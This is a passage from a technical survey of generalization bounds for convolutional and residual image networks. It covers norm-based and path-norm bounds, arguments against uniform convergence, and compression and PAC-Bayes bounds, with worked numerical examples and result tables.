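| 20,000 | 64.3 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 272.2 | 1.93 | 0.010 |
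| 182,394 | 65.0 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 259.4 | 0.61 | 0.002 |

Galanti and colleagues describe ρ/√n as a relatively tight estimate of the gap, but their bound also contains the patch sizes, the depth and the length of the pixels. The five-layer network has four layers with 3 by 3 patches and a final map of 25 positions, so the patch sizes contribute a factor of √(9⁴ × 25) = 405 and the depth another factor of 7.3. If each pixel has length 1, the full bound at the largest n is about 450, while ρ/√n is 0.15. The preprint's theorem also applies only to networks that fit the training data perfectly, and this network misclassified 2.9% of its training images.

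The quantity ρ/√n falls along with the gap, but ρ itself hardly changes beyond a few thousand images. Most of the fall comes from dividing by √n, which would shrink any stable quantity in the same way. At the largest sample sizes, the gap is also too small to measure well, because 1,000 test images per class leave a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points.

The factors omitted from ρ/√n change the conclusion about depth. In further tests on MNIST, both ρ/√n and the generalization gap generally decreased as Galanti and colleagues added layers. But each added layer with 3 by 3 patches also multiplies the full bound by another factor of 3.

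In the later conference version, Galanti and colleagues plotted full bounds for networks with 2 by 2 patches and 200 to 1,000 channels, trained on MNIST. They compared their bound with those of Golowich and colleagues, Ledent and colleagues, Graf and colleagues, and Long and Sedghi, setting the unspecified constant in Long and Sedghi's bound to 1. The bound of Galanti and colleagues was by far the smallest and close to 1 for networks with three convolutional layers. It grew exponentially with depth, though more slowly than the bound of Golowich and colleagues.

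As the section on weight sharing explained, the printed theorem is missing a factor equal to the square root of the number of positions in the final feature map. For the three-layer networks that map has 25 by 25 positions, so if the plotted values follow the printed formula, the corrected bound is 25 times larger than the plotted one.

Galanti and colleagues also report that width did not seem to affect any of the bounds, but their plots span a factor of 2⁵⁵, so even a fivefold increase would be hard to see. When they strengthened the weight decay, their bound, some of the others and the generalization gap all decreased. They state that their bounds are not practical in general, and the good results concern simple tasks.

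### Path norms of ImageNet networks

Gonon and colleagues computed path norms for PyTorch's pretrained residual networks, including batch normalization as fixed weights. With 1.27 million training images and the cross-entropy loss, their bound for ResNet18 would be informative only if the path norm were about 10 or less, but they measured 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The table also lists the L² path norm, the square root of the sum of the squared path weights. The factor in front includes everything in the bound except the path norm and the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and it uses the sharper treatment of max-pooling.

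| Network | Factor in front | Path norm | L² path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.060 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| ResNet34 | 0.072 | overflow | 110 |
| ResNet50 | 0.082 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet101 | 0.11 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet152 | 0.13 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

"Overflow" means the value exceeded the largest number that the number format used could store, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The factor in front of the path norm barely changes with depth, so nearly all the excess comes from the path norm. The bound on the error rate divides by the margin, and no choice of margin made it informative.

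The L² path norm is much smaller, but Gonon and colleagues have no generalization bound that uses it. They suggest looking for one, and also suggest that a bound based on the network's typical slopes near real images, where only some paths are active, could be much smaller.

Pruning reduces the path norm because setting a weight to zero removes every path through it. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights of a ResNet18, reset the remaining ones to values from early in training and trained again. Each round lowered the path norm by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, taking it from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on new images than the original. Good accuracy therefore does not require a path norm of 10³⁰, but even the smallest value was about 10¹⁶ times too large for the bound to be useful.

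### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

Kendall's rank correlation is a common measure of how well a quantity orders networks. It is the share of pairs of networks ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guessing.

For the six ResNet18 networks of Graf and colleagues, the norm version orders all 15 pairs correctly by generalization gap. The parameter version orders 14 correctly, for a rank correlation of 0.87, but places the Tiny ImageNet network with limited weights above the CIFAR-10 network without limits. On these networks, the parameter version gets the size of the changes wrong more than their order, which qualifies Graf and colleagues' argument that it fails to reflect the measured behaviour. The largest gap is 4 times the smallest, while the parameter version varies by a factor of 1.4 and the norm version by a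 factor of 250,000. Six networks are a small sample, and they differ in dataset or weight limits, both of which strongly affect the norms.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared over 40 measures. The networks differed in width, depth, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimizer. They stopped training each network at the same cross-entropy loss, so that all the networks fitted their training data about equally well.

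A single correlation over all the networks can be misleading. If deeper networks generalize better and also have larger norms, the norm seems useless even if it ranks networks of equal depth perfectly. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the correlations over the settings.

Many norm-based measures ranked the networks poorly, and for several of them larger bounds went with smaller generalization gaps. According to Gonon and colleagues' summary, products of layer norms correlated negatively with the gap and the path norm correlated positively. The best measures were based on how much one can perturb the weights before the training loss rises.

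Galanti and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its scores reduces this loss further. With two classes, the loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so doubling the margin from 3 to 6 lowers it from 0.049 to 0.0025. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights without changing any prediction. The squared loss does not have this effect, because it increases when scores overshoot their targets.

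Galanti and colleagues' explanation applies more to raw norms than to bounds that divide the product of norms by the margin, because scaling up the weights does not change that ratio. Stopping every network at the same loss also limits how far the scores can grow. They did not repeat the large comparison using the squared loss, so their explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages hide failures. They tested many kinds of change to the training set-up and judged each measure by the kind for which it most often predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. By this standard no measure did better than a coin flip, and every measure was always wrong for some change. Gonon and colleagues note that the path norm had particular trouble when the depth increased. Their own values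 for ImageNet networks are consistent with this, since path norms roughly grow with depth although deeper pretrained networks are usually more accurate.

The winning entry in a 2020 competition on predicting the generalization gap from a trained network and its training data measured how cleanly the hidden layers separate the classes, and did not use weight norms (Natekar and Sharma, 2020, *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*). Counting weights also ranks the two residual networks of Li and Xu in the wrong order, since the larger one has the smaller gap.

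*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for such failures. It proves that, for classes rich enough to fit almost any labels, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be tight for every training method and every source of data. The norm-based, parameter-based and path-norm bounds above are all of this kind. The theorem still allows a bound to be tight for gradient descent on photographs, but a proof of tightness would have to use some property of that combination.

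### When the class itself causes the failure

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and error on new data for all functions in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised two objections to such bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

Their first objection comes from experiments. They trained fully connected networks on growing subsets of MNIST, each time until the network classified nearly all the training images with at least the same fixed margin. The distance from the initial weights and the product of spectral norms grew so fast with the number of images n that several norm-based bounds increased, although the test error fell. A bound of the form norm/√n decreases only if the norm grows more slowly than √n.

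The evidence for convolutional and residual networks is mixed. In the two-class tests of Galanti and colleagues, ρ did not grow with n, though the training method kept every layer norm except one fixed. Gonon and colleagues saw no clear trend in the path norm of ImageNet networks as they varied the number of training images. The path norm seemed to depend more on the number of passes through the data.

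Their second objection is a theorem about linear classifiers. The following simplified example shows how it works. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, a signal coordinate equal to 2y/√n, and D noise coordinates, which are independent normal variables with variance 8/D. The squared length of the noise is therefore about 8. One step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the weight vector w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, up to scale. The classifier then behaves as follows:

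- **New inputs.** The signal contributes 2√n × 2/√n = 4 to the score times the label. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 8√(n/D), which is 0.25 for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The error rate is practically zero.
- **Training inputs.** The weights contain each training input's own noise, which adds about 8. The score times the label is about 12.
- **Flipped training inputs.** Reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and the label. The result is 4 − 8 = −4, so the classifier gets every flipped input wrong.

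Flipping the sign of the noise in a training sample gives an equally likely sample, because the noise is symmetric. If we fix a class in advance that contains the classifiers gradient descent returns on typical samples, it contains the classifier trained on the original sample even when the flipped sample is drawn. That classifier has an error of 100% on the flipped sample and almost 0% on new data. A bound on the difference between these errors that holds for the whole class must therefore be close to 100%, or fail on typical samples. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this even for the smallest useful class, which contains only classifiers that gradient descent returns and that have a small error on new data.

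In this example the classifier does better on new data than on the flipped sample, whereas a generalization bound limits only how much worse it can do on new data. But on average over samples, twice the Rademacher complexity limits the gap in both directions, including the largest amount by which any function in the class does better on new data. That amount is close to 1 here, so the complexity is at least about 1/2. The bound adds twice the complexity, so it is vacuous, as is any bound that limits the complexity through covering numbers.

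Limiting the norms does not help in this example, because flipping the noise changes the sign of the noise weights but not their size. With ‖w‖ ≈ √(12n), an input length of about √8 and a margin of 12, the capacity term is 2 × √(12n) × √8/(12√n) ≈ 1.6 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter observed a similar effect in a neural network. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input was labeled by its sphere. They trained a fully connected network with one wide hidden layer. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network generalized well to new points but misclassified the moved ones.

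### Replies to the argument

Galanti and colleagues respond that their theorem is not a uniform convergence bound, since its value depends on the norm ρ of each trained network. They divide networks into classes by norm, prove a bound for each class and combine the bounds. If the target is a linear function with weight vector w*, a classifier of norm at most ‖w*‖ fits the labels, and the bound is of order ‖w*‖/√n. With ‖w*‖ = 10 and inputs of norm 1, a few hundred examples can be enough in any number of dimensions.

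This reply is correct for such targets but does not resolve the example above, because the bound is still uniform within each norm class. The original and flipped samples lead to weights of equal norm, so both classifiers belong to the same class. The example also violates the condition that a fixed norm is enough, because the signal shrinks like 1/√n and a classifier that uses only the signal needs a weight of √n/2 to reach a margin of 1.

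*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) proves uniform convergence for simpler surrogates of the trained classifiers and separately bounds the difference between each classifier and its surrogate. In the linear example, the surrogate could keep the signal weight and drop the noise weights. This requires knowing which part of the weights is noise, and nobody knows how to separate signal from noise in the weights of a network trained on photographs.

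A bound can instead cover only functions with zero training error. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) proves, for a linear regression problem, that such a bound can explain good predictions where the ordinary kind fails. The flipped sample does not cause a problem for this kind of bound, because the classifier trained on the original sample makes errors on the flipped one and is therefore excluded.

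Such a bound needs very accurate constants, however. In the linear example, a classifier that uses only the noise also fits all the training data. For weights of equal norm, its margin is 82% of the largest possible one, but its predictions on new data are no better than chance. A bound that is too large by a factor of 1.3 cannot distinguish it from the maximum-margin classifier. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves, for the linear problem of Nagarajan and Kolter and for a two-layer network, that classifiers very close to the maximum margin generalize well, while one with half the maximum margin can fail completely. The numerical constants of the bounds for convolutional and residual networks range from about 12 to more than 1,000.

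### What the argument covers for convolutional and residual networks

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns linear classifiers, and the network in their sphere experiment is fully connected. Extending their conclusion to another network requires a second sample that is about as likely as the training data but on which the trained network fails. The theorem does not provide one for convolutional or residual networks trained on photographs, which have no obvious noise part whose sign could be flipped. The bounds for these networks may be vacuous because such samples exist, or only because the existing proofs are too loose.

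Skip connections alone do not avoid the problem. If every branch of a residual network outputs zero and training changes only the last layer, the skip connections pass the input unchanged to a linear classifier, so the example applies exactly.

Weight sharing can prevent the flipped-sample argument from applying. If one filter with 576 weights runs over the image and the network averages its outputs without an activation function, the noise in an image affects the score only through an average patch of 576 numbers. That is too few for the network to memorize the noise of 50,000 images. More generally, the argument cannot apply when a network has so few weights that a parameter count already gives a small bound. Parameter counts stop giving small bounds as deep networks gain channels and layers. Even the 20-layer residual network of Li and Xu has more than five times as many weights as CIFAR-10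 has training images.

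## Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds for convolutional and residual networks

The error bounds that fall below 100% for convolutional and residual networks are based on the trained network instead of a class defined by weight norms. They use a short description of the network, its tolerance for noise in the weights, or its predictions on images outside its training set. The tightest bounds rely mainly on those images.

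### The tightest recent bounds

The smallest values for networks trained from scratch come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. A 50-layer residual network, ResNet50, had a test error of 4.3% on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 12.4%. On CIFAR-100 its test error was 19.4% and the bound 44.6%. For ResNet18 the bounds were 13.0% and 51.1%. The method has three steps:

1. Split the training images into five parts and train five extra networks, each on all the images except one part.
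2. Classify the images in the missing part by nearest neighbours. This rule compares an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of the extra network's training images and takes the most common label among the closest ones. Record how often the rule is wrong and how often it disagrees with the extra network.
3. On the 10,000 test images, without their labels, count how often the extra network disagrees with the network trained on all the data.

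The full network can be wrong only if the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong, the rule disagrees with the extra network, or the extra network disagrees with the full one. Its error is therefore at most the sum of these three rates, plus an allowance for chance in each. The allowances are small because the extra network was not trained on the images in its missing part, so Hoeffding-type inequalities apply as they do to a network fixed in advance.

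The nearest-neighbour rule can only loosen the bound, because the extra network's own error on its missing part is never larger than the sum of the first two rates and can be measured with the available labels. The rule is useful as a diagnosis, since a low error shows that images of the same class lie close together in the last hidden layer. Hoeffding's inequality alone, applied to the 10,000 labelled test images, also gives a tighter bound, limiting the error of the ResNet50 to about 5.5%.

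*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a similar indirect method to bound the error of an unmodified ResNet18, whose test error on CIFAR-10 is 5.8%. The method trains a second network, the surrogate, that has a tight bound. The error of the ResNet18 is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two networks disagree, measured on about 9,000 held-out unlabelled images. The best surrogate, trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest, gave a bound of 17.4%. For the same ResNet18, the norm-based bound of Galanti and colleagues was 3.8 × 10²¹%.

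Bazinet and colleagues also tried surrogates with short descriptions, which gave a bound of 35.1%, and surrogates with noisy weights, which gave 28.1%. Both bounds are based on the theory below.

### Short descriptions

The bound for a class of N functions in the first section contains ln N. It extends to infinitely many functions if each has a description in bits. Fix a code before seeing the data, such that no description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a description, then add up to at most 1 over all functions. This allows us to split the permitted failure probability δ among the functions and give each one the share δ × 2^(−ℓ). Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each function with its own share, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

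error on new data ≤ training error + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A network that fits into 1.2 KB has ℓ ≈ 9,830 bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 26 percentage points to its training error. The added term reaches 100% at about 144,000 bits, or 17.6 KB. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights, which take up about 47 MB as 32-bit numbers, so it needs compression by a factor of about 2,600 before the bound can fall below 100%.

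Description length, unlike a count of the weights, separates learning from memorizing. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them encodes that information, so its description cannot be much shorter, except in rare lucky cases. The added term is then about 107%, which makes the bound vacuous. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. They could always remove half the weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy, but beyond that point the accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels.

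One can also bound the description length without compressing anything. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, imagine sending the training labels in blocks. The sender encodes each block with the probabilities predicted by a network trained on the earlier blocks, and the receiver can repeat the same training. The regret is the length of this message minus its length when encoded with the final network's predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the average description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the training method.

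The correlation between the regret and the generalization error was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is partly because the network that encodes each block of images has not been trained on that block, so the regret already includes losses on unseen images.

### Noise in the weights

A description wastes bits if it specifies weights more precisely than the predictions require. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a randomized network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. They compare Q, the posterior, with a distribution P, the prior, that does not depend on the data used for the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy

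average error of Q on new data ≤ average training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

The training error is averaged over the noise, so it rises if the noise is too strong. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged. The logarithm grows as the required confidence 1 − δ increases. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05 it is 9.1, which would add 1.0 percentage points to the bound if the divergence were zero. If Q always returns the same network and P gives that network the probability 2^(−ℓ), the divergence is ℓ ln 2, and the inequality is almost the same as the one for descriptions.

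Networks usually get normally distributed noise. If P is centred at the initial weights w₀, Q is centred at the trained weights w, and both have standard deviation σ, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

A weight that moved by 0.3 during training adds 4.5 to the KL term if it tolerates noise of 0.1, but only 0.5 if it tolerates noise of 0.3. The KL term is therefore small if the network's weights moved little or tolerate a lot of noise.

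### What a shared filter costs

A description of the network contains each shared filter once, and the receiver copies it to every position. At 4 bits per weight, a kernel with 3 by 3 filters and 64 input and 64 output channels takes 18 KB. A locally connected layer on a 32 by 32 feature map would take 1,024 times as much, or 18 MB. Even with sharing, this one kernel exceeds the 17.6 KB available for the whole network, so sharing alone does not make the bound useful.

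The effect of sharing on noise is less obvious, because an error in a shared weight occurs at every position at once. One example is a layer without an activation function whose output the network averages over P positions. The layer can use either one shared filter or P separate copies of the same trained filter, each with its own noise.

If all patches of an image are identical, noise in a shared filter causes the same error at every patch, and averaging does not reduce it. With a separate filter for each of the P patches, the errors partly cancel, so each weight tolerates √P times as much noise. There are P times as many weights, but the noise variance is also P times as large, so the two KL divergences are equal.

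If the patches are orthogonal and equally long, the errors of the shared filter at different positions are independent, so they cancel as well as they do without sharing. The layers with and without sharing then tolerate the same noise, and sharing divides the KL divergence by P. For a 32 by 32 map, this makes the square-root term up to 32 times smaller. Sharing therefore helps most when the patches of an image differ, as in the example with random signs in the section on weight sharing. The bound of Pitas and colleagues ignores how much the patches differ, because it limits the noise by its spectral norm.

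### Compressing a convolutional network by its noise stability

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, derived a short description of a network from how noise passes through it. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the signal's norm to the input of one layer of a trained VGG19. The relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above, whereas a product of spectral norms allows it to grow in every layer.

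Suppose a layer has a 64 by 64 weight matrix A with one singular value of 1 and 63 of 0.1, and the signal x lies along the direction with singular value 1. The layer preserves the length of the signal but shrinks noise in the other 63 directions by a factor of 10. If the noise is as long as the signal in each of the 64 directions, its squared length is 64 times the signal's before the layer and 1.63 times after it. Arora and colleagues define the layer cushion μ as the smallest ratio ‖Ax‖/(‖A‖_F × ‖x‖) over the layer's training inputs, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A large cushion means that the layer transmits the signal much better than noise. Here μ is 0.78, while for the identity matrix it is 0.125.

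To compress a layer with weight matrix A, the compression method fixes random matrices M₁, M₂, … with entries ±1 before seeing the data. It stores only the inner product of A with each Mⱼ (the sum of the products of corresponding entries). The average of the matrices Mⱼ, each multiplied by its inner product with A, approximates A. The error resembles random noise, which the later layers of a stable network damp, so the network needs few stored numbers.

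Convolutional layers complicate this scheme:

- Compressing the copy of the filter at each position separately gives independent errors, but it multiplies the number of stored numbers by the number of positions.
- Compressing the filter once and reusing it makes the errors at different positions depend on each other. They no longer resemble independent noise, and the proof that later layers damp them fails.

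As a compromise, Arora and colleagues build compressed copies of each filter such that any p of them are independent, which takes p times as many parameters as one copy. The copies behave like fully independent ones even if p grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

With L layers, γ as the margin and S as the greatest length of the vector of scores on the training images, the capacity term is of order

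(a × L × S/γ) × √(Σᵢ qᵢ/n), with qᵢ = β² × ⌈k/t⌉²/(μᵢ² νᵢ²),

up to logarithms. Here k is the width of the filter, t is the stride, and νᵢ is a cushion for the layers above layer i. The constant a limits how much the ReLUs shrink the activations, and β measures how evenly the later layers use the positions of the image. The factor ⌈k/t⌉² is 9 for 3 by 3 filters with stride 1.

They measured these quantities on a VGG19 with a validation error of 7.6% on CIFAR-10, and multiplied each qᵢ by the square of the layer's constant a to get an effective number of parameters. This number was about 22,700 in the twelfth layer, which has 2.36 million actual weights. In the sixth layer it was 3.5 million, almost six times the actual number. The seven layers they list add up to 4.2 million. With 50,000 images, √(Σ q/n) is at least 9 before the other factors are included, so the bound is vacuous. It was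 still many orders of magnitude below the norm-based bounds in the same comparison, the smallest of which was about 10¹⁵.

As expected, Arora and colleagues also found larger layer cushions in AlexNet when they trained it on true CIFAR-10 labels than when they trained it on shuffled ones. However, their theorem bounds the error of the compressed network, not the trained one. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended these bounds to the trained network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

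### Bounds below 100% from compression and PAC-Bayes

Zhou and colleagues were the first to reach a bound below 100% on ImageNet. They took a MobileNet, removed 67% of its weights and rounded the others to a short list of values. The compressed network took 452 KB, or effectively 350 KB after accounting for the noise its weights tolerate. With the square-root inequality, this size would add 88 percentage points to the training error of 35%, giving a vacuous bound of 123%. They used a sharper inequality by Catoni, which never exceeds 100%, and obtained a bound of 96.5%. The compressed network was wrong on about 40% of the validation images.

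Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions by training fewer parameters. They write the weights as θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the vector of random initial weights and P is a fixed random matrix, and train only the short vector w. They round the entries of w to a few levels that they choose during training, then encode them using fewer bits for the more frequent levels. This compressed a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 to 1.2 KB.

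In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) instead trained the centre and noise level of every weight by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound.

In the table of main results, "prior data" means the training images that determined the prior or the starting network. The rows for Lotfi and colleagues and for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues have no test error because they come from a comparison by Lotfi and colleagues that lists only bounds.

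| Source | Network and dataset | Prior data | The bound covers | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | none | pruned network with noise | 96.5% | about 40% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | none | randomized network | 90.0% | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | convolutional, CIFAR-10 | a separate part | randomized network | 16.7% | – |
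| Lotfi and colleagues | small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | none | compressed network | 58.2% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | a separate part | compressed network | 16.6% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MobileViT (convolution and attention), ImageNet | none | compressed network | 93.5% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | a separate part | compressed network | 40.9% | – |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | compressed surrogate | 20.2% | 15.0% |
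| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 60% or 70% | randomized surrogate | 14.0% | 11.3% |

The bounds fall sharply when part of the data determines the prior, but the inequality then applies only to the remaining images and what the network learns from them. Lotfi and colleagues showed that such a bound can be small even when the network learns nothing from those images. They trained a network on the first part of the data and applied Hoeffding's inequality to its errors on the rest, without further training. The resulting bound was as good as, or better than, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors. They conclude that only bounds with a prior independent of the data explain the whole learning process.

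The surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues support this conclusion, because nearly all the learning took place during pretraining, which the bound does not count. After pretraining on half of the images, the best compressed surrogate used only 0.03 KB, about 250 bits, and was at most slightly better than the pretrained network. The randomized surrogate had a KL divergence of 1.6, which is very small for a network with millions of weights.

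More recent work has tightened the inequalities themselves. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) shows how to optimize a bound on the classification error directly during training. The paper describes its CIFAR-10 bounds as the first below 100%, although the table contains several earlier bounds below 100%.

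A bound with a data-independent prior can be small merely because its capacity term divides the KL divergence by n, the number of training images. In *Position*, a critique of generalization measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) recomputed the compression bounds on CIFAR-10 for training sets of different sizes and found that the KL divergence stayed flat as n grew. This is plausible because a trained vector of fixed length takes about the same number of bits to encode however many images there are.

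### Moving from the compressed network to the trained one

Most of these theorems bound the error of a compressed network that is less accurate than the original. The compressed ResNet18 of Bazinet and colleagues has a test error of 15.0%, compared with 5.8% for the original, and its error bound is 20.2%. Extending this bound to the original network requires adding the rate at which the two networks disagree, which raises it to 35.1% even though the original is more accurate.

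Randomized networks have a similar problem. Göring and colleagues added noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 67%, but a nearest-neighbour rule on the last hidden layer was still 84% accurate. The final linear layer was less tolerant of noise than its input features. For a PAC-Bayes bound on the whole network, the noise has to be small enough for this layer, even if the convolutional layers would tolerate more.

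### Tests of convolution and skip connections

A compression bound can show a benefit from an architecture if networks with that architecture can fit the data with shorter descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 weights each. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the smaller bound. When they rearranged the pixels of the images, destroying the relation between neighbouring pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. The rearrangement did not affect the fully connected network. With shuffled labels, both networks had bounds of 100% at every length of the trained vector.

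The convolutional and fully connected networks have the same number of weights, so the difference between them on CIFAR-10 must come from how well convolution suits images, not from a smaller weight count. The difference disappears when the image structure is removed. The comparison does not separate the effect of weight sharing from that of local connectivity, since the fully connected network has neither.

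In a second test, Lotfi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on rotated handwritten digits, with and without filters equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. The equivariant networks were more compressible and had smaller bounds. These filters extend weight sharing from shifts to rotations, and the benefit again appeared where the data had the matching symmetry.

The evidence on skip connections is weaker and points in the opposite direction. Lotfi and colleagues found that their small convolutional network gave better bounds than residual networks did. Its error bound on CIFAR-10 was 58.2%, compared with 74.7% for a ResNet18 trained in the same kind of random subspace. But the small network has only about 63,000 weights if its kernels are 3 by 3, so the two networks differ far more in size than in their connections. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds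 favour small networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better. A test of skip connections would need two networks that differ only in those connections.

In principle, an identity connection adds nothing to either kind of bound, because it has no weights to encode or perturb. It could also shorten the network's description. If a residual branch contributes little, one bit can switch it off and the signal still passes through, whereas a plain layer cannot simply be removed. A 2025 bound by Dziugaite and Roy may exploit something similar. According to Bazinet and colleagues, it works by finding a smaller network with low error inside a large one, and it applies only to networks with residual connections and gated activations, which multiply one signal by another.
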